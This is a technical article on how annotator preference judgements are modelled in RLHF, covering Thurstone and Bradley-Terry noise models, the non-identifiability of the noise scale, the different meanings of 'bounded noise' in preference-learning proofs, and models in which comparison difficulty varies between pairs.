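# Stability of human preferences and the assumption of bounded noise in annotator judgements

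## How a preference judgement is modelled: reward, noise and scale

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of quality. An annotator, a person who judges model outputs, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators may disagree with each other, and the same annotator may choose differently on another occasion. Developers therefore use a statistical model in which each judgement reflects the difference in quality between the responses plus random noise. The usual version assumes that the size of the noise is the same for all pairs, people and times. Many proofs about learning from preferences also assume a limit on that size, or on the differences in quality relative to it. Psychologists and economists were debating assumptions of this kind long before language models were trained.

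The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After collecting many judgements, a developer fits a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The developer adjusts this network to make the choices annotators made as probable as possible under the model, then tunes the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. In some interfaces, annotators say how much better one response is, but Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, notes that almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The strength of a preference must therefore mostly be inferred from the choices, using the model of noise.

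### Adding noise to a reward

The reward of a response is how good it is to the person judging, which economists call utility. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the reward gap is δ = r_A − r_B. An annotator who could read both rewards without error would always pick A when δ is above zero.

Real observers waver. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from that fact in 1927. A person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on successive occasions gives different verdicts, and Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, concluded that the impression a specimen makes is not fixed but fluctuates around a most common value. In modern notation each response gets a random term on top of its reward, and the larger sum wins:

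A beats B when r_A + ε_A > r_B + ε_B.

The random terms, ε, represent everything the analyst does not know. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) lists incomplete or untrustworthy answers and inconsistent preferences among the possible causes of this randomness, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. The analyst then only has to choose a distribution for ε.

Suppose both terms follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, with scale s. This s is the noise scale, the size of the random part of a judgement in reward units. Write w_A for e^(r_A/s) and w_B for e^(r_B/s). The probability that A's sum falls below some value x is then exp(−w_A·e^(−x/s)), and likewise for B. For A to win, A's sum has to land at some x while B's lands below it. Adding up over every possible x gives an integral of B's cumulative probability times A's density. That product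 equals w_A/(w_A + w_B) times the density of another Gumbel variable, and a density integrates to one. So

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/s)) = σ(δ/s),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the Gumbel proof along with more than a dozen other derivations. They trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

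Thurstone used normally distributed noise terms instead. If the two terms are independent and each has standard deviation τ, their difference has standard deviation √2·τ, and the choice probability becomes Φ(δ/(√2·τ)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Either choice of noise can be justified. An impression tends towards a normal distribution if it is the average of many small stimuli, and towards a Gumbel (for most common kinds of stimulus) if it is the largest of them. Hamilton and colleagues say that the two fitted models usually look very similar in practice.

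The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are most alike when the reward gap is small. A Gumbel term has variance π²s²/6 (TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* writes this in terms of 1/s), so at s = 1 the difference of two terms has a standard deviation of about 1.81. If the normal model has the same spread, a gap of 1 gives a choice probability of 0.73 under Bradley-Terry and 0.71 under Thurstone. At a gap of 5, the worse response is chosen 0.67% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.29% under Thurstone. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts more than twice as many reversals for such lopsided pairs, but it takes a great many judgements of them to tell which model is right.

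### Thurstone's dispersions

In Thurstone's full law, each specimen has its own "discriminal dispersion", the standard deviation of the impressions it makes, which is large for an ambiguous specimen. The law also allows the two impressions in one judgement to be correlated. Thurstone then simplified the law in steps, which he called cases. Case III drops the correlation. Case V also makes all dispersions equal, so the distance between two specimens is 1.414 times the normal deviate that matches the observed choice proportion, in units of the common dispersion.

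Thurstone thought Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling" of handwriting or school essays, but wrote that its assumption "should not be made without experimental test." A later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, aimed to provide a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V. The Bradley-Terry model used in reward modelling resembles Case V rather than Case III, because it uses the same s for every response.

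When dispersions differ, two pairs of specimens can produce the same preference rate even though they lie different distances apart on the scale. Thurstone gives an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Specimen B has 1.5 times the dispersion of A, and C has 1.5 times the dispersion of B. B lies one A-dispersion above A on the scale, and C lies one B-dispersion above B, so the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Yet observers should prefer B to A and C to B equally often, in 71% of judgements.

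### Why only the ratio matters

When the reward gap is δ = 1 and the noise scale is s = 1, the annotator picks the better response with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.99 at s = 0.2 and falls to 0.55 at s = 5. It approaches 1 as s approaches zero, and 0.5 as s grows without bound.

Multiplying every reward and the noise scale s by the same positive number k changes the gap from δ to kδ and the scale from s to ks, so the ratio δ/s and every choice probability stay the same. Statisticians therefore say that the ratio is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it, and that the scale is not. Rewards also lack a natural zero, because only differences enter the formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the usual remedy, which is to make the rewards sum to zero or to set one of them to zero.

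Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, met the same problem when inferring payoffs from the moves of players in a game. They could not tell a consistent player with small payoffs from an erratic player with large ones, so they fixed the overall size of the payoffs in advance. If that size is ten times too large, the estimated noise is also ten times too large, but the relative weights of the features that make up a payoff do not change. The same algebra applies to annotators.

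Reward models conventionally set the scale s to 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) includes the scale explicitly, then notes that it can be absorbed into the utility values. With s = 1, annotators pick the better response 73% of the time when the two rewards differ by one unit. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, also set the scale to 1 in modelling travel decisions, with the warning that the scale still exists even though it is not identifiable.

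That warning matters when s varies, because setting s to 1 is a harmless choice of unit only if s is the same for every judgement. For example, if three pairs each have a true gap of 1 but are judged under noise scales of 0.2, 1 and 5, an analyst who sets s = 1 throughout will infer gaps of 5, 1 and 0.2 from the choice frequencies. The largest inferred gap is 25 times the smallest, even though the true gaps are equal.

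### Stable rewards, stable noise

"Stable preferences" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

If rewards are stable over time, an annotator who returns to a pair after a month finds the same difference in quality between the two responses. Her rewards for both responses could fall by the same amount without changing the probability that she chooses either one. Lambert doubts that rewards are stable in RLHF. He lists drift during and after labelling, and dependence on context and framing, among the ways in which preferences depart from utility theory. Betancourt also notes that utilities can depend on the order in which a person encounters the choices.

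The noise scale s may be the same for every pair. Two haiku are easier to hold in mind together than two long answers on tax law, even if the gap in quality is the same, but a model with a single s assumes that this difficulty has no effect. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) contrasts this conventional view, in which all randomness comes from how close the options are in utility, with models in which the difficulty of comparison can vary from pair to pair.

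The noise scale may also be stable across people, though a rested specialist and a hurried crowd worker can have the same taste and differ in how reliably they act on it. Two people may also be equally consistent but want opposite things, in which case their rewards differ but their noise does not. Thurstone saw the difficulty when he moved from one observer judging many times to a group in which each member judges once. He thought it safe to treat the group's impressions as normally distributed unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen. He later applied Case V to single judgements from a group in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, where one might expect prejudices to split the group. Modern preference datasets pool single judgements from many annotators, so they resemble that design far more than they resemble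 one observer judging repeatedly.

An annotator who picks A in 55% of repeated judgements may be close to indifferent, may have a clear preference but a large noise scale s, or may have changed her mind around the middle of the experiment. The choice frequency alone cannot separate these possibilities.

### What "bounded noise" can mean

Researchers who assume "bounded noise" bound the scale of the noise, or something that depends on the scale, and the name covers three different assumptions. The phrase suggests a hard limit on the random term itself, but Gumbel and normal terms have none. Under the Bradley-Terry model with s = 1, a response that is worse by 10 units still wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. If both random terms had to lie between −m and m, the better response would always win when the gap exceeded 2m, and the choice curve would reach 0 and 1 instead of only approaching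 them. Thurstone considered one distribution with hard limits, the rectangular, and asserted that it would fit observed proportions badly, though he printed no data to show it.

A bound on the noise scale has the form s ≤ s_max. It is often written as a lower bound on the inverse scale β = 1/s, where a high β means consistent choices. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model without a separate reward model, uses β for an unrelated setting that controls how far the language model may move from its starting point. The bound on s restricts the preference model only if the rewards have a fixed unit, such as a range from 0 to 1. Otherwise, an analyst can satisfy any positive s_max by dividing the rewards and s by the same large number, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

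A bound on the relative reward gap has the form |δ|/s ≤ B. It keeps every choice probability between σ(−B) and σ(B), so B = 5 allows probabilities from 0.7% to 99.3%. This limits how consistent choices can be, ruling out annotators who are too reliable or pairs that are too lopsided, whereas a bound on s limits how noisy choices can be. Virk and colleagues impose a condition of this type by requiring every action in their games to have a minimum probability.

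The flip rate is the share of recorded labels that are the reverse of what a noiseless judgement would give. A bound on the flip rate keeps this share below one half. In the Bradley-Terry model, the flip rate on a single pair is σ(−|δ|/s), which is below one half whenever the gap δ is nonzero but approaches one half as the gap shrinks. To guarantee a flip rate of at most 20% on every pair, |δ|/s must be at least 1.39, which excludes near-ties. Limiting the average flip rate over a dataset to 20% is a much weaker condition. Labels can also flip for reasons unrelated to the gap, such as a click on the wrong button.

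So the bound on relative gaps is an upper bound on |δ|/s, while a guaranteed maximum flip rate for each pair is a lower bound on it. A dataset of near-ties satisfies any upper bound even though its labels are close to random, while labels rarely flip in a dataset of obvious contrasts, which violates any modest upper bound. A theorem that assumes "bounded noise" may need either property, and evidence that the data has one doesn't support a theorem that needs the other.

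### Asking twice

This model would be easier to check if researchers could observe choice probabilities directly. Thurstone's original law required each pair to be compared often enough to yield a proportion. In reward modelling, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response usually enters only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a proportion. A cheap improvement is to show the same annotator the same pairs a second time and record the share of answers that match, known as the repeat agreement.

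Let p be the probability of picking the better response, and suppose the noise in the second judgement is independent of the noise in the first. The answers match if both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². Hence

a = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + (2p − 1)²) / 2.

For p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. An annotator who is right four times in five agrees with herself only about two times in three. Under the Bradley-Terry model the link to the noise scale looks like this:

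| Gap over scale, δ/s | Picks the better response | Flip rate | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

If every pair had the same p, one could recover it from the repeat agreement rate by inverting the formula. Because pairs differ, repeat agreement over a dataset gives only the average of (2p − 1)². An agreement rate of 68% is consistent with p = 0.8 on every pair, which gives a flip rate of 20%. It is equally consistent with annotators who are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, which gives a flip rate of 32%. These two cases are the extremes, so with independent repeats, 68% agreement shows only that the average flip rate is between 20% and 32%.

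Independence is also a strong condition. An annotator who remembers her earlier answer will repeat it, which raises agreement without making a fresh judgement less noisy. If her preference changes between the two occasions, agreement usually falls. For example, if p was 0.8 and her preference reverses completely, agreement drops to 32%.

In another reading of the Bradley-Terry model, as Sun and colleagues spell it out, each annotator is deterministic. She adds a fixed personal bias to each response's reward and always picks the response with the larger sum, so the randomness comes entirely from which annotator gets the pair. The choice probability across the population is still σ(δ/s), but every annotator would agree with herself 100% of the time, so repeats would carry no information about p. The formula for a would instead describe the agreement between two annotators drawn at random. Fresh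 noise within a person and fixed differences between people give the same probabilities in data with one judgement per pair, so distinguishing them requires repeat judgements by the same annotator.

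## What a bound on the scale does in proofs and algorithms

Theorists who study learning from preferences usually assume near the start of a paper that rewards lie within a limited range, because the mathematics requires it. The limit guarantees that every judgement carries some information about the size of the reward gap, and it allows theorists to prove that a certain number of judgements is enough whatever the true rewards are. In some training methods, it also prevents a numerical search from diverging. None of these reasons depends on how consistent annotators really are, so the assumption can be false even when it is convenient.

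### How much one judgement reveals

Suppose an analyst already knows the noise scale s and wants to estimate the reward gap δ. Let y be 1 if A wins a comparison and 0 if B wins, and let p = σ(δ/s) be the probability that A wins. A small change in δ alters the log-probability of the recorded choice at a rate of (y − p)/s. The variance of that rate is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity:

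I(δ) = p(1 − p)/s² = σ'(δ/s)/s²,

where σ' is the slope of the logistic function. With n independent judgements, the standard error of a good estimate of δ is about 1/√(n·I). For a true gap of 1 the numbers are:

| Noise scale s | Better response wins | Information about δ | Judgements for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
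| 10 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |

At s = 10 the annotator is close to tossing a coin. At s = 0.1 the worse response almost never wins, and her judgements would look much the same if the gap were 2 instead of 1. The last column is only a rough guide in that row, since the worse response would win only about once in 22,000 judgements. The information peaks at s ≈ 0.42, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Measuring the size of a gap therefore requires an annotator who makes some mistakes but not too many, so |δ|/s has to stay away from both zero and infinity.

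A small s causes no problem if the analyst only wants to know which response is better. At s = 0.1, a single judgement is almost certainly right, whereas at s = 10 she needs about 1,100 judgements for the majority to be right 95% of the time. But developers also use reward models to tune language models for average reward. A large loss on a few prompts can then cancel small gains on many, so the sizes of the gaps matter.

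Reward models fix s at 1, so very consistent judgements appear as very large reward gaps. Theorists therefore write the limit on consistency as a limit on the range of rewards.

### When one response always wins

If A wins k of n comparisons with B, the maximum-likelihood estimate of δ/s, the value that makes the record most probable, is ln(k/(n − k)). The estimate is 2.2 for nine wins in ten and 4.6 for 99 in 100. For ten wins in ten it is infinite, because the likelihood σ(δ/s)¹⁰ keeps rising as δ grows. Such records are common. The better response wins all ten comparisons 28% of the time when the true gap is two noise scales, and 94% of the time when it is five.

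Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that, with many items, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the first group has beaten some item in the second. A preference dataset in which each response appears in only one comparison fails this condition. If every response had its own free reward, the estimated gap in every comparison would be infinite.

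Using one network to score all the responses partly keeps the gaps between a reward model's scores from growing without limit, because conflicting labels on similar pairs restrict those gaps. A network flexible enough to fit every label could still keep lowering its loss by widening all the gaps.

An analyst can impose a hard limit on the gap, and the estimate then equals that limit when one option wins every comparison. Fang and colleagues describe two softer remedies, a penalty on large rewards and a prior distribution over them, which are often equivalent. For a single comparison with s = 1, subtracting (c/2)·δ² from the log-likelihood gives an estimated gap of 1.63 when c = 0.1 and 3.36 when c = 0.01. Both estimates use the same single win, so the apparent preference strength doubles only because the analyst chose a different c.

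### A limit on the parameters

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gave an early theoretical analysis of offline RLHF, which uses a fixed dataset. The reward is assumed to be linear, r = θ·φ, where φ is a known vector of d features of the prompt and response and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The length of φ is at most L, the length of θ is at most B, and a footnote sets the noise scale to 1.

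They introduce the limit B, together with a condition that the weights sum to zero, "to ensure the identifiability" of θ. Fixing the noise scale already settles the unit of reward, however, and B does its main work later, in the bound on the estimation error. That bound is proportional to

√((d + log(1/η)) / (γ²n)), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)),

where η is the probability that the guarantee fails. (A further term, which depends on B and a regularisation setting, drops out when the data cover the features well enough.) The constant γ equals σ'(LB), the slope of the logistic function at a gap of LB.

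The slope of σ matters because it determines the curvature of the loss that is minimized to fit θ. Randomness in the labels changes the gradient of the loss, which moves the minimum by roughly the change in gradient divided by the curvature. Each comparison contributes curvature in proportion to σ' at its own reward gap, so pairs with large gaps contribute almost none. Without a limit on the gaps, the whole loss could be nearly flat.

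The guarantee gets worse quickly as the limit rises. The required number of judgements grows with 1/γ², so raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 870. Two responses can in fact differ by as much as 2LB if their features point in opposite directions, and Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in the corresponding constant for rankings split into pairs.

They describe their lemma as a generalisation of a 2015 result by Shah and colleagues, in which every item had a separate reward. The bounded range therefore entered RLHF theory from older work on the statistics of ranking.

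Limiting the parameters does not make the fitted reward safe to maximise. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which a system that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons n above one, even though the estimate respects the limit B. Their remedy, pessimism, scores each option by the lowest reward still plausible given the data, which lowers the scores of options that the data hardly cover. On the same problem, the pessimistic system's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

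### The exponential cost of a wide range

In online RLHF, the developer collects new judgements during training, on responses that the current model writes. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that every reward lies between −Rmax/2 and Rmax/2, so two rewards differ by at most Rmax. They say that in all earlier guarantees for this setting, the number of judgements required grows exponentially with Rmax.

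The exponential comes from converting probabilities back into rewards. Judgements directly reveal only how often one response beats another. Near a gap of δ, a small error in the reward gap changes the choice probability by σ'(δ) times as much, so

error in the reward gap ≈ error in the probability / σ'(δ).

A proof that covers every permitted gap must use the smallest slope, σ'(Rmax). Its reciprocal, e^Rmax + 2 + e^(−Rmax), is roughly 10 at Rmax = 2, 150 at Rmax = 5 and 22,000 at Rmax = 10.

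The loss of information is real, not just an artefact of worst-case proofs. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and annotators compare each with a bad response whose reward is 0. The good responses win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons per good response. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. If the rewards are 10 and 11 instead, comparing with the bad response takes about 300,000 comparisons per good response, while comparing the good responses directly still takes about 15.

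Careless errors increase the number of comparisons the indirect route needs. If 1% of labels flip at random, that number rises from 2,000 to about 6,700, because the accidental upsets obscure the rare informative ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that wide ranges are common in practice. On a question with a unique correct answer, they reason, the right response beats a wrong one nearly every time, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent near-certainty only by a large gap in scores. The argument is sound within the model, but the paper does not examine whether annotators choose the right answer that consistently.

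### Choosing a closer opponent

The example with the two good responses suggests solving this problem by comparing responses of similar quality. Chen and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which works in stages. In each stage, the current model writes one response to each prompt and a frozen opponent writes the other. An annotator picks the better one, and the algorithm updates the current model by direct preference optimization with an added bonus for exploration. Earlier algorithms based this bonus on predicted reward, while SE-POPO bases it on the predicted probability of beating the opponent. When the stage ends, the trained model becomes the opponent for the next stage.

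The first opponent may be far worse than the best possible model. Even so, a stage makes progress. If the best response would beat the opponent almost always, then a model that has learned to win nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward. After about Rmax stages the opponent is good enough for the final step, which rests on the following inequality. Take any response y whose reward is at most one unit above the opponent's. Then

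r(best) − r(y) ≤ 20·Rmax·[P(best beats opponent) − P(y beats opponent)].

The factor in front is now proportional to Rmax, whereas in the worst-case argument it was proportional to e^Rmax. The complete guarantee requires a number of judgements proportional to d·Rmax⁷/ε², up to logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and ε is the loss in reward the developer will tolerate.

The number of judgements needed still rises steeply when it grows with the seventh power of Rmax. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of judgements, so a factor of e^Rmax in the error becomes a factor of e^(2Rmax) in the number of judgements. At Rmax = 10, the exponential factor is about 490 million and the seventh power is 10 million. At Rmax = 5, the exponential factor is smaller, at about 22,000 compared with 78,000. These figures leave out constants, so they are weak evidence of which algorithm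 would need fewer labels at moderate ranges.

The theorem also keeps most of the usual assumptions. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single noise scale, and rewards have a finite range. The developer must know this range at least roughly, because it determines the number of stages. The true reward function must belong to the set that the algorithm searches. The main proof also requires choice probabilities to be linear in known features, though an appendix reportedly relaxes this. If the noise scale differed from pair to pair, a gap of one unit would no longer mean a close contest on every pair, and the argument about opponents would need revision.

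Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human annotators. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterated direct preference optimization. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates corrected for response length were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively. These gains are modest. The experiments do not test the exponential claim, because none of them varies the range of rewards.

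In a smaller experiment, researchers trained one model on comparisons between its own responses and another on comparisons with responses from the original model. After the second round, each beat the original model in about 87% of comparisons, but the first had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09. By then, the win rate against a weak opponent barely reflected the difference in reward.

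### What remains of the bound in 2026

Proofs that use the smallest possible slope for every comparison give looser bounds than necessary, because they treat close contests as lopsided. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) identifies this shortcut as a common source of exponential dependence on the reward scale. (A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins.) A better proof uses the slope at the comparisons actually made.

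The tool for this is a property of the logistic function called self-concordance, which limits how fast the slope can change. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) restates the main lemmas from work by Faury, Abeille and their colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Moving from z₁ to z₂ changes the slope by at most a factor of e^|z₁ − z₂|. That still looks exponential, but the average slope along the way is at least

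σ'(z₁) / (1 + |z₁ − z₂|),

which falls much more slowly. Between gaps of 0 and 5, for example, this formula guarantees an average slope of 0.042. The true average is 0.099, and the smallest slope on the interval is 0.0066.

The same lemma helps explain the SE-POPO inequality. If response y is within one unit of the opponent, the slope at their gap is at least 0.197. The average slope from there up to the best response is at least 0.197/(1 + Rmax), so dividing a difference in probability by this average multiplies it by at most (1 + Rmax)/0.197, a factor that grows only in proportion to 1 + Rmax.

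Using local slopes reduces how much a wide range weakens the guarantee, but a limit is still needed. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* notes that the displayed guarantee for Logistic-UCB-2, one algorithm of this kind, leaves out its dependence on a fixed limit on the size of the parameters.

Other recent work uses the older assumption unchanged. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that explores kinds of response that past comparisons have covered poorly. The paper assumes "without loss of generality" that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and limits the length of the weight vector to S. Rewards for any finite collection of responses do lie in some finite range, but the size of that range matters because the margin of error in the analysis contains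 a factor of 1/σ'(S), which is again 150 at S = 5 and 22,000 at S = 10.

The implemented algorithm does not use that factor, because Zhang and colleagues find the theoretical margin cumbersome to compute and replace it with a chosen constant divided by the median uncertainty of past comparisons. A developer could therefore run the method without choosing a value for S. If S turned out to be far too small for real annotators, the code would run the same way, but the proof would no longer cover them.

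### A bounded scale for each pair

Some researchers bound a scale for the sake of the optimiser. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from the complaint that the ordinary loss ties reward gaps too rigidly to choice probabilities. They wanted larger gaps for clear preferences and smaller gaps for ambiguous ones, so they gave each training pair its own scaling factor τ. If g is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

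−τ·log σ(g/τ) + ρτ, with τ0 ≤ τ ≤ τmax.

The constant ρ, which must be greater than −log 2 (about −0.69), sets how readily τ grows. During training, the algorithm finds the best τ for each pair with a few steps of Newton's method, then holds it fixed while adjusting the reward model. The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over a set of probability distributions. Here the distributions are weightings of the two possible outcomes of a single comparison, and τ is the multiplier that keeps them close to an even split.

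Suppose annotators would choose the first response in a pair with probability p. For any given τ, the best reward gap is τ·ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this gap into the expected loss gives τ·(H(p) + ρ), where H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its unpredictability. This expression is linear in τ, so the best τ is at one end of the permitted range, τ0 if H(p) + ρ is positive and τmax if it is negative (the paper's Proposition 3.1). The method needs the ceiling τmax because without it the best τ for a clear preference would be infinite.

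With ρ = −0.5, τ0 = 0.1 and τmax = 5, the switch comes just above p = 0.80:

| Choice probability p | Best τ | Reward gap, adaptive loss | Reward gap, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.81 | 5 | 7.3 | 1.45 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 11 | 2.2 |

Raising agreement from 80% to 81% multiplies the ideal gap by about 50. The order of the pairs is still correct, but the sizes of the gaps now depend on the settings of the loss at least as much as on the annotators.

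In real training each pair typically has one label, so the algorithm cannot observe p and has only the gap g that the reward model currently assigns. For ρ = −0.5, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to τ to zero gives τ = |g|/1.39, which is then clipped to between 0.1 and 5. Within that range, the loss is linear in the size of the gap, falling by 0.2 per unit when the model agrees with the label and rising by 0.8 per unit when it disagrees. Averaged over many labels, training therefore widens a gap only if annotators agree with its direction more than 80% of the time, which causes the jump in the table.

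Hong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with preference labels computed from the simulator's true reward. When they picked the settings that gave the best behaviour, the adaptive loss raised the return (the total true reward earned) on every task:

| Task | Return, ordinary loss | Return, adaptive loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | +6% |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | +9% |
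| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | +28% |

The reward models predicted preferences about as accurately with either loss, though slightly less accurately with the adaptive loss on two of the three tasks. So the improvement seems to come from the sizes of the gaps rather than from a better ranking. When the researchers picked settings by prediction accuracy alone, returns dropped under both losses but remained higher with the adaptive loss, at 1,135 against 745 on Hopper.

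The evidence from language is thinner and now old. The researchers trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue, and used Claude 2 as the judge. They report higher win rates than ordinary direct preference optimization on both tasks. The printed figures are for dialogue, where a model trained with a variant of the loss won 56.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 53.4% for the ordinary method. The variant was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences, at 53.6% against 54.4%.

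This variant penalises τ² and drops the ceiling τmax. The best τ then rises smoothly as choices become more predictable, and the penalty keeps it finite. A different penalty can therefore replace the ceiling, which is good evidence that τmax was never a claim about annotators. The ceiling still mattered where it was used, since about 60% of the factors on the Ant task and 40% on summarisation reached it, and the researchers had tuned it to get good results.

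τ divides the reward gap just as the noise scale s does, but it does not estimate how noisy an annotator is. A pair that annotators find hard to judge has a large s, whereas Hong and colleagues designed τ to be small for ambiguous pairs. On the summarisation data, τ rose with the confidence that annotators recorded on a four-point scale, so it carries some information about preference strength. But the algorithm computes τ from the reward model's own gap, not from repeated judgements. Once the reward model is trained, the developer discards τ and optimises the policy on r alone.

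## What can be learned when the noise scale differs between pairs or people

If the noise scale s differs between pairs or people, setting it to 1 does more than choose a unit. We can usually still learn from choices which of two responses is better, though a standard reward model can get even that wrong. To learn how much better it is, we need further assumptions or many judgements from the same annotator.

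### Pairs that are hard to compare

In 1976 Henry Halff proposed a model in which the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x beats y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here u is utility (or reward), F is an increasing function such as the logistic, and d(x, y) is the difficulty of comparing x with y. The difficulty replaces the noise scale and can differ between pairs.

Suppose three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A and B follow the same plan, so an annotator can check them line by line, while C takes another approach. With a logistic F, the numbers might look like this:

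| Pair | Reward gap | Difficulty d | Better answer wins | Gap in Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 1.9 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.2 | 79.6% | 2.4 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain. A beats B with log-odds of 5 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with log-odds of 6, or 99.8% of the time. The true log-odds are 1.4, so no set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits all three pairs. The last column gives the best fit to equal numbers of judgements on each pair. It makes the gap between A and B about four times the gap between B and C, when the true gap is half as large.

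That fit puts the answers in the right order, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and A is the one with the unusual approach, so that d is 2.5 for both of its pairs and 0.2 for B and C. A then beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. Overall, B wins 74% of its comparisons and A wins 55%. With equal numbers of judgements on each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by total wins, so it puts B first, even though A has the highest reward and beats each of the others more than half the time.

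### Stochastic transitivity

Researchers look for differences in difficulty by checking whether choice frequencies are consistent across three options. Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z more often than the smaller one, unless all three are equal. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that x beat z at least half the time.

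Any model with one reward per option and one noise scale, such as Bradley-Terry, implies strong transitivity. In the table above, strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 99.3% of the time, while moderate transitivity would require more than 73.1%. A beats C 79.6% of the time, which satisfies the moderate condition but not the strong one.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, proved that moderate transitivity is exactly what Halff's model implies when d is a distance. Choice frequencies over a finite set of options fit the model, for some u, d and F, if and only if they are moderately transitive. A distance must obey the triangle inequality, so d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). The ratio of gap to difficulty for x and z is therefore at least

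(gap of x and y + gap of y and z) / (d(x, y) + d(y, z)),

which is a weighted average of the ratios for the other two pairs and cannot be lower than the smaller of them. In the table, this average is (0.2 × 5 + 2 × 1)/2.2 = 1.36. If d(A, C) were 5, which breaks the triangle inequality, A would beat C only 65% of the time and moderate transitivity would fail. Without the triangle inequality, He and Natenzon show, the model implies only weak transitivity.

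Moderate transitivity still rules out much more than weak transitivity does. For three options with a known order and no equal frequencies, weak transitivity allows six rankings of the three choice probabilities, and moderate transitivity allows four. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that weak transitivity allows.

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo ran an experiment in 1969 that isolates the difficulty of a comparison well, because they knew the true differences in area. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape and 67% of the time against the one of different shape. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, so under a logistic model the noise scale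 was about 2.4 times as high for the dissimilar shapes.

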